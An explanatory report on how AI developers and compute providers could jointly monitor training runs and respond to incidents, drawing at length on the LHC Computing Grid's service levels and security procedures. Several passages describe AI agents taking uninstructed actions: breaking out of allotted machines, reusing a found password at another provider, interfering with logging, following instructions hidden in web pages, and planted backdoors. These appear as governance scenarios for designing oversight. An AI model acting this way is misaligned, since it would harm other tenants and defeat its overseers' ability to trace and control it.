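# Shared oversight and incident response across providers of large AI training compute

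## Who holds large AI training compute and what has to be overseen

Under shared oversight of AI training compute, which is so far hypothetical, the companies whose chips train one AI model would jointly monitor the training, keep records of it and respond when something goes wrong. The issue arises because OpenAI and Anthropic, which develop frontier models (the most capable of their time), rent chips from several owners at once, and some of those owners sell AI models of their own.

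### Training clusters and the companies behind them

A training cluster is made up of many AI chips connected by a network fast enough for all of them to work on one model. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) uses "cluster" for any compute that works as a single system, even if its parts are far apart. Owners usually concentrate the chips in large data centres, because communicating over long distances is less efficient. Training takes more operations (single arithmetic steps) than any other part of development. After the main training, developers put the model through further stages such as reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and receives a score, and they can run these stages on different clusters.

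Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, defines an AI data centre as a group of buildings, usually less than 10 km apart, that share a hardware owner or a facility operator. The buildings need not share a network, so a data centre is not necessarily a single cluster. An owner may also divide a site among several customers (Epoch AI, *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, 2026), so a site's size is only an upper limit on the size of any one training run there.

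Several parties share responsibility for a training run. The chip owner pays for the hardware and decides who may use it. The data-centre operator supplies power, cooling and physical security. The cloud company rents out the machines and runs the software between the hardware and the customer. According to the Atlantic Council's *Securing cloud infrastructure for AI*, the customer specifies the workload and the cloud company executes it. Its services include allotting processors, storing training data and model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), keeping logs and controlling who can log in. The developer writes the training code, chooses the data and sets the limits within which its AI agents may act. An outside evaluator tests the model for dangerous abilities or behaviour, with whatever access the developer grants.

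One company can fill most of these roles, as Meta does at its own sites. Other projects split them further. For example, under a plan called Anthropic Direct, outside partners will provide the land and electricity and run the data centres, while Anthropic leases the computing capacity, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*. "Compute provider" here means any organisation that owns or operates AI chips and lets its own teams or others run work on them.

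The Carnegie Endowment (2022) observed that close ties between cloud companies and their business customers create shared responsibilities, which make it harder to respond to an incident and inform those affected. Participants in a May 2026 workshop held by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) described the same difficulty with AI. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, model companies, resellers, cloud companies and other vendors may each control records or means of repair that the others need.

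### Present holdings

Epoch AI estimates the size of large sites from satellite images, permits and company statements. In late November 2026 its list covered 99 sites with a combined 15.7 gigawatts of IT power, the power the computing hardware can draw. The five largest appear below. The users listed are taken from Epoch AI's separate table of record-holding sites, which dates from earlier in the year.

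| Site | Owner | Users | IT power (MW) | Computing capacity (H100 equivalents) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Cursor, Anthropic | 1,246 | 1,475,000 |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | Anthropic | 1,037 | 818,000 |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | OpenAI | 824 | 1,019,000 |
| Prometheus | Meta | Meta | 676 | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 |

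Meta is the only one of the five owners that does not let other companies use its site. SpaceXAI, the AI business of Elon Musk's SpaceX, develops the Grok models and shares its site with Anthropic, a direct rival.

The last column uses a common unit because the chips differ. Amazon installs its own Trainium chips, while Microsoft, Meta and SpaceXAI mainly use Nvidia's. Epoch divides each chip's maximum speed at 8-bit precision by that of the Nvidia H100, which is 1,979 trillion operations per second, according to the notes to *Largest AI Data Center*. Sites rank differently by computing capacity than by power, since Abilene draws about a fifth less power than New Carlisle but has about a quarter more computing capacity.

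Epoch expects its estimates of IT power to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time, and the gap between Colossus 2 and New Carlisle is smaller than that. At the start of November, Epoch still ranked New Carlisle first, with Colossus 2 at 946 MW. The list covered about 26% of the world's AI computing capacity as of 31 March 2026, or 5.2 million H100 equivalents out of 20.2 million. Epoch looked for the largest sites first, so the missing capacity is probably mostly in smaller ones. This matters for joint oversight because a developer could place part of a run at a site that no public list contains.

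### Developers that rent from several providers

Anthropic is the best-documented case because it filed a prospectus for a stock-market listing on 26 October 2026. It gets compute from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, and calls Amazon its primary cloud provider and training partner. UA.News reports that Anthropic has built its own software to distribute workloads across chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD.

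The contract terms vary widely. Anthropic must spend at least $110 billion with Amazon's cloud business by April 2036, whether or not it uses the capacity, and can cancel only if Amazon commits a material breach, according to Mint's *Explained*. Its agreement with SpaceX began in May 2026 with all of Colossus 1, a site of more than 300 MW and 220,000 Nvidia chips, Quartz (2026) reported. According to a SpaceX filing summarised by Chowdhry in *Anthropic*, the price was about $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 for capacity at Colossus 1 and 2, and either side could leave with 90 days' notice. Further agreements up to October raised the possible total to $120.5 billion through 2029. Kobie (2026), in *Reports*, adds a reported six-year, $45 billion deal with the cloud company Nscale for 460 MW.

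An investigation can outlast a 90-day exit, so a provider's duty to preserve logs and answer questions would have to continue after the contract ends.

The number of Anthropic's suppliers is much more certain than the total value of its deals. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) gives one total, while MarketWatch reached $807 billion by adding up commitments and potential spending on differing terms. The public filing redacts the total, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (IBTimes UK).

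Epoch's table also lists OpenAI as a user of sites owned by Microsoft and Oracle, and as the future user of sites owned by SoftBank and by G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates. SoftBank's two sites had no running chips at their latest readings in early 2026, and Epoch projected the first capacity in the Emirates for December. OpenAI's Stargate programme with Oracle and SoftBank had plans for about seven of its target ten gigawatts of capacity by May 2026, according to Quartz (2026).

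None of this shows that a single training run has used several companies' clusters at once. The Next Web (2026) reports that Anthropic trains and serves its Claude models on Amazon's, Google's and Nvidia's chips, but different models, or different stages of one model, could be running in different places. The prospectus doesn't settle the question either. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that Anthropic describes its compute as one shared resource for all workloads and gives no percentage split among the chip families. The same article estimates that at least $5.9 billion of the $8.9 billion Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026 went to training, research and internal use.

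Compute providers that invest heavily in AI developers gain less insight into them than one might expect. Amazon has invested $13 billion in Anthropic since 2023, but Mint reports that its shares carry no votes and that it has neither a board seat nor an observer. Amazon can therefore learn about a training run on its machines only through the service contract, its own monitoring or the law.

### The four tasks

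**Operational oversight** means deciding which workloads may start, within what limits, and who may pause or stop them. Today each developer does this for its own runs and each provider for its own machines. A joint arrangement would need rules on questions such as whether a provider that cuts off a suspicious job must tell the others, so they can check the same developer's jobs on their clusters.

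**Escalation** means passing an incident to people with more authority or a wider view, by fixed rules and deadlines. It can fail over small details. SecureWorld's *Who Owns the Cloud Incident at 2 AM?* asks whose severity scale applies when the customer considers a case urgent but the provider's support desk ranks it one level lower, and whether the provider has a record of who may make requests for the customer. A customer with three providers has three severity scales and three lists of authorised callers to deal with. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that agencies had not defined how they would coordinate a response with their cloud providers and did not measure response times.

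**Accounting** means recording who used how much compute, where, when and for what. Sastry and colleagues consider compute unusually suitable for this because it can be measured, reported and verified, whereas data and algorithms, the other inputs to AI, are easy to copy and share. The basic unit is the chip-hour, one AI chip in use for one hour. Chip-hours on Trainium and Nvidia hardware have to be converted to a common unit before they can be added. Purpose is harder to record than quantity when training and serving customers use the same pool of chips.

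**Monitoring** means watching systems while they run to detect faults, intrusions or unexpected activity. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, official US guidance of October 2026 lists these layers to watch: the model, the harness (the software that gives the model its tools), the host machine and the network. In a rented cluster, the developer has the best view of the model and the harness, while the provider generally has the better view of the physical host and the network.

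### Three kinds of incident

A service failure is a breakdown with no hostile or disobedient actor behind it, such as a broken switch or a faulty software update. An intrusion from outside is an attack on the system or its information, such as the theft of model weights. The third kind is newer, and US agencies did not formally define it until 16 October 2026, in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* by NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The agencies use "SI", for "super intelligence", where others use "AI", because an executive order requires the term in official communications, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

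The agencies define a **control incident** as an occurrence in which one or more AI agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. The definition covers only rules, explicit or implicit, that define the scope of the task or ensure human oversight. An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor any adversary directed the agent to take it. A control incident can happen during development, evaluation or use, and need not affect anyone outside the company. A **near miss** is an occurrence that did not become a control incident but "presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so".

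The agencies distinguish a control incident, in which the AI system is the source of the trouble, from a cybersecurity incident, in which a system or its information is the target. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's computers without instruction. A control incident can also fall outside computer security, for example if an agent makes payments that nobody authorised. NIST is considering a similar division in its general guidance, with one part for cybersecurity incidents involving AI and a possible second part for misuse, malfunction and unintended actions, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

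Under this definition, the agencies count an agent's action as instructed even if the agent was obeying commands that an attacker hid in a web page. They do the same for a model with a deliberately planted backdoor. A co-founder of the security company Mitiga objects in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that this creates a blind spot for the outsiders whom such actions harm. His firm sells incident response, but his objection matters in practice when several providers act together. In the first hour of an incident, nobody may know whether a hidden instruction caused the agent's behaviour, so rules that send control incidents to one team and intrusions to another would require responders to classify the incident before they have investigated its cause.

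The word "operator" raises another problem when work runs on rented machines. Suppose an agent in training breaks out of its allotted machines and reads another customer's files. For the developer, this is a control incident, but the provider sees one customer's account attacking another, which looks like an ordinary intrusion until the developer explains what was running.

### An example with three providers

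In this example, developer D trains one model on the clusters of providers A, B and C. D runs the main training at A, then uses B and C for reinforcement learning, in which copies of the model act as agents in simulated computer systems. C also sells a model that competes with D's. Amazon, Google and SpaceXAI likewise supply compute to Anthropic and compete with it. The division below is typical of ordinary rental, but contracts or special hardware could change it.

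| Party | Can see | Cannot normally see |
|---|---|---|
| D | Its code, data, model and agents' actions at all three sites; its own total of compute used | The providers' hardware beneath its jobs; access by their staff; other tenants |
| A | Its own machines, power use and network traffic; D's account and chip-hours at A | What D's model is learning; anything at B or C |
| B | The same for its own site, including other tenants whom D's agents might reach | What D's agents were told to do; anything at A or C |
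| C | The same for its own site | D's instructions and results, which D has commercial reasons to withhold from C in particular |
| An outside evaluator | The outputs and records that D hands over | Whether those records are complete |

Some facts appear only when the parties combine their records. Suppose one of D's agents at B finds a password, and a copy of that agent at C uses it an hour later. B sees an odd file access and C sees a normal login. D might connect the two from its agents' transcripts if the agents have not interfered with the logging. Without D's help, neither provider has reason to suspect a link.

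D knows the total amount of compute it used, but nobody else can confirm that total without both the chip-hour figures from each of A, B and C and an assurance that there was no fourth provider.

Flaws in shared software are a third case. In July 2025, researchers at the security company Wiz disclosed a flaw in an Nvidia software toolkit that let a program escape from its container, the sealed compartment in which it runs. The flaw affected customers regardless of which cloud they used. The Atlantic Council, which recounts the episode, found no mechanism for identifying flaws that several cloud platforms share. A could therefore fix such a flaw while B and C remained vulnerable.

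Rival clouds have no joint system for training runs, which is unsurprising because they lack one even for ordinary software flaws. Evidence on how one might work is therefore indirect. The closest working examples are scientific computing centres in many countries, which have long shared workloads, usage records and security teams but are not commercial rivals. The AI incidents of 2025 and 2026 show how companies behaved when problems spread from one to another. Voluntary compute pools, accounting designs and technical tests of monitoring help show what is feasible. Economics and law help show whether competitors would take part, or could be made to.

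## The LHC Computing Grid: a tiered federation in operation

The Worldwide LHC Computing Grid (WLCG) is a federation of computing centres that store and analyse data from the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the particle accelerator at CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva. Universities and national laboratories own the machines, with support from public funding agencies. The users are the physics collaborations that run the collider's experiments, chiefly ALICE, ATLAS, CMS and LHCb. The grid has been running for more than 20 years, according to Litmaath's *WLCG evolution towards the High-Luminosity LHC* (2026). Its members have had to settle several questions that joint oversight of AI compute would also raise, such as what each site owes the others and how to add up compute from different kinds of machines.

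### Size and tiers

WLCG's *Worldwide LHC Computing Grid* puts the grid's current size at more than 170 centres in over 40 countries, with over a million processor cores and two exabytes (two billion gigabytes) of storage. CERN says the grid runs over two million tasks a day. Litmaath gives a count of more than 140 sites, while WLCG's *Welcome to the Worldwide LHC Computing Grid* gives around 160. These counts may differ partly because a federation, which is a group of sites, counts as one member. Most of the cores are in ordinary processors, so their number cannot be compared with the H100 equivalents of an AI data centre.

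Each tier has its own duties, which WLCG describes as follows.

- **Tier-0** is CERN's own data centre. It keeps the first copy of the raw data, does the first pass of reconstruction (working out from detector signals which particles went where) and sends the results to the Tier-1 centres. All the data pass through it, but it supplies only about 20% of the computing capacity.
- **Tier-1** consists of fifteen large centres with round-the-clock support. Each keeps a share of the raw and reconstructed data, reprocesses data on a large scale and passes data on to Tier-2 centres.
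- **Tier-2** consists of about 150 sites, typically at universities and other scientific institutes, which run analyses and simulate collisions.

Physicists also use local clusters or single computers, sometimes called Tier-3, with which WLCG has no formal relationship.

A centre's tier depends more on what it undertakes to do than on how much compute it has. For 2017, Tier-2 centres together pledged 43% of the processing capacity, more than the Tier-1 centres (34%) or CERN (23%), according to *WLCG Resources* (Bird, 2017). Only CERN and the Tier-1 centres supplied tape, which holds the long-term archive. According to GridPP (2014), the British part of the collaboration, a Tier-1 centre must be able to preserve data for 20 years or more, moving them from one generation of tape to the next. It also runs some services for the whole grid and tries out new software before other centres install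 it. GridPP observed that the tiers were already blurring in 2014, because some Tier-2 centres could handle work that had once run only at Tier-1. The main remaining differences were Tier-1's higher level of service and its custody of data.

### The memorandum of understanding

Members' obligations come from memoranda of understanding that funding agencies or institutions sign with CERN. WLCG (2023) counted 66 such memoranda. Members, not CERN, are responsible for funding whatever they have promised. In return, the experiments credit members in their scientific papers.

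The memorandum's main text dates from around 2004. Jones (2022), in *WLCG MoU Annexes*, called it almost "sacred text" because any change would mean collecting all the signatures again. The drafters put what was likely to change, including the service levels, the pledges and the lists of centres, into annexes that the collaboration can revise by itself. The members were supposed to review these every year but did not. In May 2024 the Collaboration Board, on which every member sits, approved new versions, which cleared a backlog of about 20 years, according to Meinhard (2024), in *Collaboration Board Meeting*. The board removed much obsolete text and left the required service levels unchanged.

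Among the other governing bodies, the Management Board supervises the work and an Overview Board resolves conflicts. The Management Board includes the technical heads of CERN's centre and the Tier-1 centres, and the experiments' computing coordinators. The Overview Board includes the experiments' spokespersons and representatives of the agencies that fund the Tier-1 centres, so both users and funders help settle disputes. Jones thought a memorandum written today would describe the parties as clients and providers, with the clients setting requirements and the providers adjusting them to what they can deliver.

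The service levels set a maximum delay in responding to a problem and an average availability over the year. The table gives the main figures for Tier-0 and Tier-1 from CERN and GridPP.

| Tier and service | Service stopped | Capacity down by over 50% | Capacity down by over 20% | Yearly availability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tier-0: recording raw data | 4 hours | 6 hours | 6 hours | 99% |
| Tier-0: reconstruction and sending data to Tier-1 | 6 hours | 6 hours | 12 hours | 99% |
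| Tier-1: accepting data from Tier-0 | 12 hours | 12 hours | 24 hours | 99% |
| Tier-1: network link to Tier-0 | 12 hours | 24 hours | 48 hours | 98% |
| Tier-1: data-intensive analysis, collider off | 24 hours | 48 hours | 48 hours | 98% |
| Tier-1: other services, prime hours | 2 hours | 2 hours | 4 hours | 98% |
| Tier-1: other services, outside prime hours | 24 hours | 48 hours | 48 hours | 97% |

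The first four rows apply while the collider is running. During prime time, Tier-2 centres must respond within 2 hours if the problem affects end users' analysis and within 12 hours otherwise. At all other times they have 72 hours. Their availability target is 95%. *WLCG Service Availability* (Renshall, 2006) defined prime time as 08:00 to 18:00 on weekdays in the host laboratory's time zone.

These limits are looser than they may look. Girone (2012) pointed out that the response time is the maximum delay before someone acts, and that the memorandum covers repair time only indirectly, through the availability targets. A target of 98% allows about 175 hours of downtime a year, and 95% allows about 438. If a fault affected a minor service on a Saturday, a Tier-1 centre could start work after 20 hours, take three days to repair it, and still meet both the response limit and the availability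 target, provided there was little other downtime that year.

### Pledges, and what happens when they fall short

A pledge is the amount of processing, disk and tape that a site promises to an experiment for a year. The experiments, which want more, negotiate the total with the funding agencies, which have limited budgets. This negotiation goes through two bodies. The Computing Resources Scrutiny Group, made up of independent experts, checks whether an experiment's request is justified. Each funding agency has a vote on the Computing Resources Review Board, which is chaired by CERN's most senior scientific officer.

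Bird sets out the calendar. Buying hardware on this scale takes about a year, so the process has to start early. For a pledge year that begins in April 2027, it would run like this:

1. In autumn 2025 the scrutiny group takes a first look at the experiments' requests.
2. In spring 2026 it reviews them again and confirms them, in time for sites to order equipment.
3. In autumn 2026 the funding agencies confirm what they will pledge.
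4. On 1 April 2027 the pledges take effect, and they last until 31 March 2028.

Experiments often ask for adjustments at the third step, when it is too late to affect most purchases. The collaboration originally wanted an outlook of three to five years but found it impractical because nobody could foresee the collider's schedule or the agencies' budgets that far ahead.

For each experiment, a site pledges only two or three numbers: processing capacity, disk and, where the site has it, tape. WLCG's *Resource Pledging Process* (2018) defended this simplicity, partly because managers without technical knowledge decide the pledge in some countries. It also noted that a single number for the year gives a site no way to indicate that its new machines will be late, other than by email, or that it has a grant for extra capacity in certain months. The proposed remedy was to allow quarterly pledges.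 Britton (2024) still listed finer-grained pledges among draft actions.

The LCG Collaboration's draft *Memorandum of Understanding* (2004) provided for a yearly report on what each centre pledged, what was available and what the experiments used. Centres got credit for what was available, so a centre could meet its pledge even if the experiments left its machines idle. Capacity can also arrive late. On 9 May 2017, more than a month into the pledge year, Bird reported that sites had not yet installed everything for 2017 and that he expected the full amount by June.

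The memorandum, as quoted by Bird, sets out what happens if the pledges do not cover the approved requests. The review board first asks the agencies for further contributions. If that fails, it refers the matter to the LHC experiments committee, a scientific body that may require the experiments to scale down or rank their requests. The experiments bear the consequences of the shortfall, and the site that fell short pays no fine. The 2004 draft stated that the memorandum was not legally binding, and it left the collaboration, and then the review board, to deal with defaults.

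Sites have other reasons to deliver. GridPP warned in 2014 that closing the British Tier-1 centre would be "hugely damaging" to the reputation of its parent research council. The centre then supplied about 30% of LHCb's worldwide computing and storage, so closing it would also have hurt British physicists' own work. Leaving is also slow, because a site must give a year's notice, find another home for the data it holds and get the review board to approve the migration plan.

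The federation has little control over national budgets. GridPP estimated that its Tier-1 centre could meet its commitments with 17.5 full-time staff. With 15 it would run a higher risk of missing them, and with 7 it could not provide full cover outside working hours. Rising hardware prices also strain these budgets, and Litmaath blames "AI factories" for the latest increase.

### From a failed test to an incident report

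If the storage system at a Tier-1 centre stops accepting data from CERN one evening while the collider is running, the grid's automated tests of site services begin to fail. The site's own monitoring probably catches the fault too. At the British Tier-1 centre, an "admin on duty" watched the service and sorted incoming tickets by day, and an on-call team took over at night. The centre guaranteed a response within two hours, and GridPP reported that staff responded to the vast majority of faults in under 20 minutes.

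The experiment can open a ticket in GGUS, the grid's shared helpdesk, and mark it as an alarm if it is urgent. *GGUS-MoU-Values*, from EGI, a European federation of research computing sites and a WLCG partner, says that anyone who submits an alarm ticket, or a ticket on behalf of a team, must choose the area of the memorandum that the fault affects. Here that would be "acceptance of data from the Tier-0 centre". Since the areas match the rows of the service table, both sides can look up the limit, which is 12 hours for a complete stop. This avoids some of the trouble that arises when a customer and a provider use different severity scales, but some remained, since Girone was still proposing common definitions for service incidents in 2012.

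EGI has a procedure for escalating tickets that a site doesn't resolve. The regional operator on duty passes the ticket to the manager of the national grid, copies in the site's administrator, and may also telephone to check that emails are arriving. The manager finds out why the site hasn't responded and agrees on a plan with it, which may mean retiring the faulty service. Problems that the national level can't solve go to EGI's central operations team without delay. Everyone records their communications in the same ticket. EGI has a separate procedure for cases in which the regional operators are the problem.

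Serious failures lead to a written review. Shiers's *Draft Service Intervention and Problem Resolution Targets for WLCG Services at CERN* (2008), which CERN had not yet discussed, proposed that operators respond to 99% of alarms within 30 minutes and to all of them within an hour. Any missed target would automatically trigger a post-mortem. An automatic trigger is also sensible for rival companies, because an inquiry can start without one company accusing another.

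WLCG discusses current problems at weekly operations meetings and deals with longer-term changes at a monthly coordination meeting. It also runs rehearsals called "data challenges", in which many sites move data at the same time to find out where the system fails. The next is due in February and March 2027. The planned load is half of what the upgraded collider will need, and Litmaath doubts that the available hardware will allow it.

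The project office circulates draft reports of each site's availability, which sites can contest. Under WLCG's *SAM recalculation policy*, agreed in 2018, a site has 10 days to open a ticket and must show that the monitoring system, not the site, was at fault. To keep out trivial claims, a Tier-1 centre's request qualifies only if the correction would lift the centre to a 97% threshold or if the disputed periods total more than 20 hours.

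After two decades, overviews of the whole grid are still "tricky and incomplete", according to Litmaath, because experiments and sites use many different monitoring systems.

### Counting compute on unlike machines

An hour on a new processor core does more work than an hour on an old one, so adding up core-hours would favour sites with old equipment. WLCG corrects for this with a benchmark, a standard set of programs that gives a machine a score for its speed. In outline, the calculation is:

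usage = cores × hours × score per core

If site A runs 1,000 cores for 100 hours at a benchmark score of 10 per core, and site B does the same at a score of 15, both report 100,000 core-hours. But when those hours are multiplied by the benchmark score, A has supplied 1,000,000 units and B 1,500,000.

The current benchmark, HEPScore23, consists of seven workloads from modern particle physics. WLCG and EGI have both adopted it. It measures how fast a machine runs the kind of program its users run, which H100 equivalents do not. A chip with a high rated speed but slow memory would score well in H100 equivalents but worse on a benchmark of this type.

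HEPScore23 covers two families of ordinary processor. Support for graphics processors, the chips most used for AI, was still being developed in June 2026. The hardware underlying commercial clouds also has no standard score. WLCG is now replacing its accounting software with two newer systems, partly to handle cloud machines, supercomputers and new types of chip. A European project that supports the work runs until 2029. Developers and providers of AI compute would be starting with hardware that WLCG's well-tried system does not yet cover.

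### Availability and reliability

Reports on sites distinguish between two measures:

availability = time up ÷ total time

reliability = time up ÷ (total time − scheduled downtime)

A 30-day month has 720 hours. If a site is up for 684 hours, down for 24 hours of scheduled maintenance and down for 12 hours because of a fault, its availability is 684 ÷ 720, or 95.0%. Its reliability is 684 ÷ 696, or 98.3%.

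Definitions of availability vary. In 2006, Renshall defined it as time running divided by *scheduled* up-time, which is the formula for reliability above. The site in the example meets a 98% target under Renshall's definition but misses it if the whole month counts. A contract that promises "98% availability" without a formula leaves room for dispute over whether the target was met.

Excluding scheduled downtime from reliability also gives sites a reason to call every interruption scheduled. *Scheduling of Service Interruptions at WLCG Sites* (Shiers, 2006) addressed this by setting a procedure for announcing interruptions and counting all others as unscheduled. If the site in the example had not announced its 24 hours of maintenance properly, its reliability would have dropped to 95.0%. Users need both the reliability and availability figures, because a site that properly announced 360 hours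 of maintenance and ran without a fault for the other 360 would be 100% reliable but only 50% available.

The best published series of availability figures comes from the British Tier-1 centre. Its availability rose from 92% in 2009 to 99.5% in 2013, cutting annual downtime from about 700 hours to about 44. It dipped slightly in 2012, when two major electrical failures at the site reduced it by one percentage point. GridPP credits the improvement to automation, more resilient equipment, reviews of past incidents and closer contact with the experiments, which allowed staff to schedule maintenance when it would do least harm. This is the centre's own account, in a document that argued for its continued funding, but others could check the availability figures. WLCG regularly reported on its sites to the funding agencies, and Bird and Foffano's *Report on Project Status, Resources and Financial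 Plan* (2013) set out six months of reliability figures for CERN and the Tier-1 centres side by side.

### Letting a central team run services at a site

Sites in the grid have always let outsiders' programs run on their machines. The experiments send "pilot jobs", which start on a site's computers, fetch physicists' tasks and run each task in a container to limit any damage. Letting an outside team install and manage a permanent service inside the site is a bigger step. If 40 sites used the same data cache, for example, a central team could fix a flaw in all 40 copies in an afternoon, while 40 local administrators would each get to it when they could. But a thief who stole the central team's passwords might get into all 40 sites.

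WLCG set up a working group on this arrangement, which it called federated operations. The group started from the principle that anyone who operates a service must meet the security, accountability and incident-response duties of both the institution that hosts it and the grid or experiment. If a central team takes over the service, the site needs to know that the team will meet those duties. The group's main task was to write a trust model, a document stating who is involved, what duties they have to each other and under what conditions a site may delegate the operator's responsibility.

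The group planned to survey what assurances the sites wanted, then compare those with the practice of SLATE, a project led from US universities that already placed centrally managed services at research sites. The comparison would cover incident response, the ability to trace who did what, and service agreements. The group would then look for gaps, write the trust model, and test it against WLCG's existing security policies. It set itself a deadline of 31 May 2020, but its page listed no finished documents on 1 June.

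That is weak evidence that the task was too hard, because a volunteer group can miss a deadline for many reasons, and the pandemic in spring 2020 is an obvious possibility. It does show that sites that had worked together for well over a decade still considered the question unsettled. In the example of developer D and its three providers, the equivalent would be a monitoring service that D or a coordinating centre ran inside the clusters of A, B and C. Each provider would want to know what data the service could access and who could change it, and C would have particular reason to ask because it competes with D.

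### What carries over to AI companies

Groep (2026), in *IT Security for complex infrastructures*, asks why independent institutions would give up some control to parties outside their policies and jurisdiction. Part of his answer is that academia is a "high-trust" environment, which can rely on existing relationships, self-assessment and peer review. WLCG's sites want the same experiments to succeed, receive public money and do not compete for customers. When one site fails, the others lose part of a shared result, whereas a cloud company may gain a customer when a rival fails. Providers of AI compute would therefore have more reason to dispute test results, withhold incident reports and object to a table that ranks them by reliability.

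Of the grid's practices, its measurement techniques depend least on goodwill. A fixed list of services, a stated formula, separate figures for pledged, available and used capacity, and a ten-day window for appeals would be useful to companies that distrust each other, and some would be more useful to them than to physicists. A neutral body would have to run the tests, because AI providers are unlikely to accept a competitor in that role.

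WLCG's legal structure may be easier to copy than its cooperative habits. Under the 2004 draft, CERN would sign the same memorandum with each of the other parties, so that sites could take on common duties without negotiating with one another. A developer could write the same service levels, ticket categories and accounting units into its contracts with A, B and C. This would help a lot with broken hardware and disputed bills, but much less with oversight of the developer, because the company whose agents had caused a control incident would also be coordinating the response.

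The time limits would also have to change, because they suit service failures, where delay usually means lost computing or, at worst, lost data. The password in the earlier example got from B to C within an hour, whereas WLCG's rules give a Tier-1 centre up to 12 hours to react even to a complete stop in the flow of data from CERN. The 30-minute alarm target in Shiers's draft is nearer to what an AI incident would need, but it would help only if an operator had recognised the event as an alarm.

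The WLCG experiments have used commercial clouds for years through special projects, often sponsored by the cloud companies, but have so far found their own sites cheaper. Litmaath considers clouds suitable for computing and for extra copies of data, but says the experiments must be able to abandon any data they store there. The permanent copies therefore have to stay at Tier-0 and Tier-1 centres, which are bound by a year's notice and an approved migration plan.

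## Incident response across research computing sites

A physicist on the LHC grid can run programs at dozens of sites with one set of credentials, meaning the passwords, keys or certificates that prove who a user is. Anyone who steals those credentials can do the same. EGI CSIRT's *Assessment of the incident response processes in a Distributed Infrastructure* (2019) lists eleven past incidents, eight of which involved stolen credentials or guessed passwords. (EGI CSIRT is EGI's computer security incident response team.)

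Several parties then have to act. The experiment can expel the user, each site can block the user from its own machines, and the authority that issued a certificate can revoke it. EGI CSIRT (2019) concluded that one security team could not deal with such an incident alone. Grid policy leaves security decisions to each site, so the central team mostly coordinates people over whom it has no authority. A coordinating centre for AI compute providers would probably also start without authority over them.

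### From the local team to the centre

According to WLCG, anyone who suspects an incident must first contact the local security team. That team informs either EGI CSIRT or the security team of OSG, which coordinates sites in the United States. Luna and Cutrina (2024) explain in *CERN's role in WLCG Security Operations* that the WLCG security officer, who works at CERN, deals with policy and coordination for the whole grid, while EGI's response task force handles incidents and tracks software flaws.

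EGI sets these deadlines for an affected site.

| What the site must do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Report to its local team, its national security officer and EGI CSIRT | 4 hours after discovery |
| Isolate the affected machines and preserve the evidence | 1 day after discovery |
| Announce any downtime | 1 day after isolation |
| Analyse the incident and correct the fault | 4 working hours after each request from EGI CSIRT |
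| Send a closing report with the lessons learned | 1 month after the incident is resolved |

The times are local working hours unless a site has agreed otherwise. If a site works from 09:00 to 17:00 and discovers an intrusion at 16:00 on a Friday, its first report is due at noon on Monday.

Staff must not switch off or restart an affected machine, because that would destroy evidence in its memory. They must also be able to produce logs from the six months before the discovery for successful remote logins and for the machines that submitted jobs, and from the three months before it for most other services.

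The first warning about an incident can be very short. The template in EGI's *How to report a security incident* has room for a suspicious network address and a request that other sites look for it. EGI usually forwards the message unchanged to all security contacts. The message is labelled AMBER under the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of colour labels that limit how information is shared. Here AMBER means that recipients may share the message with trusted security teams that need to know. The closing report must be labelled AMBER or the stricter RED. EGI CSIRT's duty officer checks whether the attacker's addresses and methods match an earlier case, and the team appoints a coordinator to keep the investigation moving.

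The duty officer can also put a user on an emergency suspension list. EGI distributes the list to sites over a dedicated network, according to Crooks, Gabriel and Ellis (2023), in *Secuirty Service Challenge SSC-23.03, challenging incident response of CMS resources*. EGI CSIRT may recommend suspending a whole site, but its mandate requires others to carry out the suspension. If a site has left a serious flaw unpatched, the response task force opens a ticket with a three-day deadline. EGI's operations team sends reminders and suspends the site if nobody replies.

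The US rules give the central security team more power, but over a smaller area. *OSG Incident Response Policies and Procedures* (Shah, 2019) lets the lead responder suspend any OSG user, service, job or whole experiment until the team has resolved the incident. But the policy covers only OSG's own infrastructure and software, and the team can only offer help with incidents at member sites. OSG's *Incident Discovery and Reporting* requires sites to report incidents "immediately" but sets no limit in hours.

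To encourage sites to report, OSG's *Site Responsibilities for Security* promises not to endanger a site's public reputation and to consult the site before disclosing anything about it. Companies worried about losing customers would want at least these protections.

When an incident happens outside working hours, Shah considers it reasonable to take the affected OSG service offline until the next business day, because data integrity matters more than constant availability. This would be expensive for AI companies. Anthropic's contract with SpaceX reportedly costs about $1.25 billion a month, so leaving all that capacity idle from Friday evening to Monday morning would waste roughly $110 million. AI companies would need staff on call who can decide within minutes which machines to isolate.

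### The 2019 attack on EGI's own systems

*Security operations* (Gabriel, 2023) describes how, in April 2019, attackers broke into the server that hosted EGI's wiki and other services. The wiki's maker had disclosed a critical flaw in the software on 20 March. The first confirmed attack came on the afternoon of 8 April, and staff detected it around lunchtime on 10 April. They quickly isolated the malicious processes and patched the flaw that evening. A week later they restored the servers from a backup of 3 April, initially losing two weeks of data. At least two closely related organisations suffered similar attacks.

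The forensic team found no sign that the attackers had copied data, though they could have captured the passwords of people who logged in. The greater difficulty was that EGI CSIRT lost EGI's mail, which it relied on to reach sites, and the private wiki where it kept its own notes. It had to use other messaging services and move its shared documents to a system hosted elsewhere.

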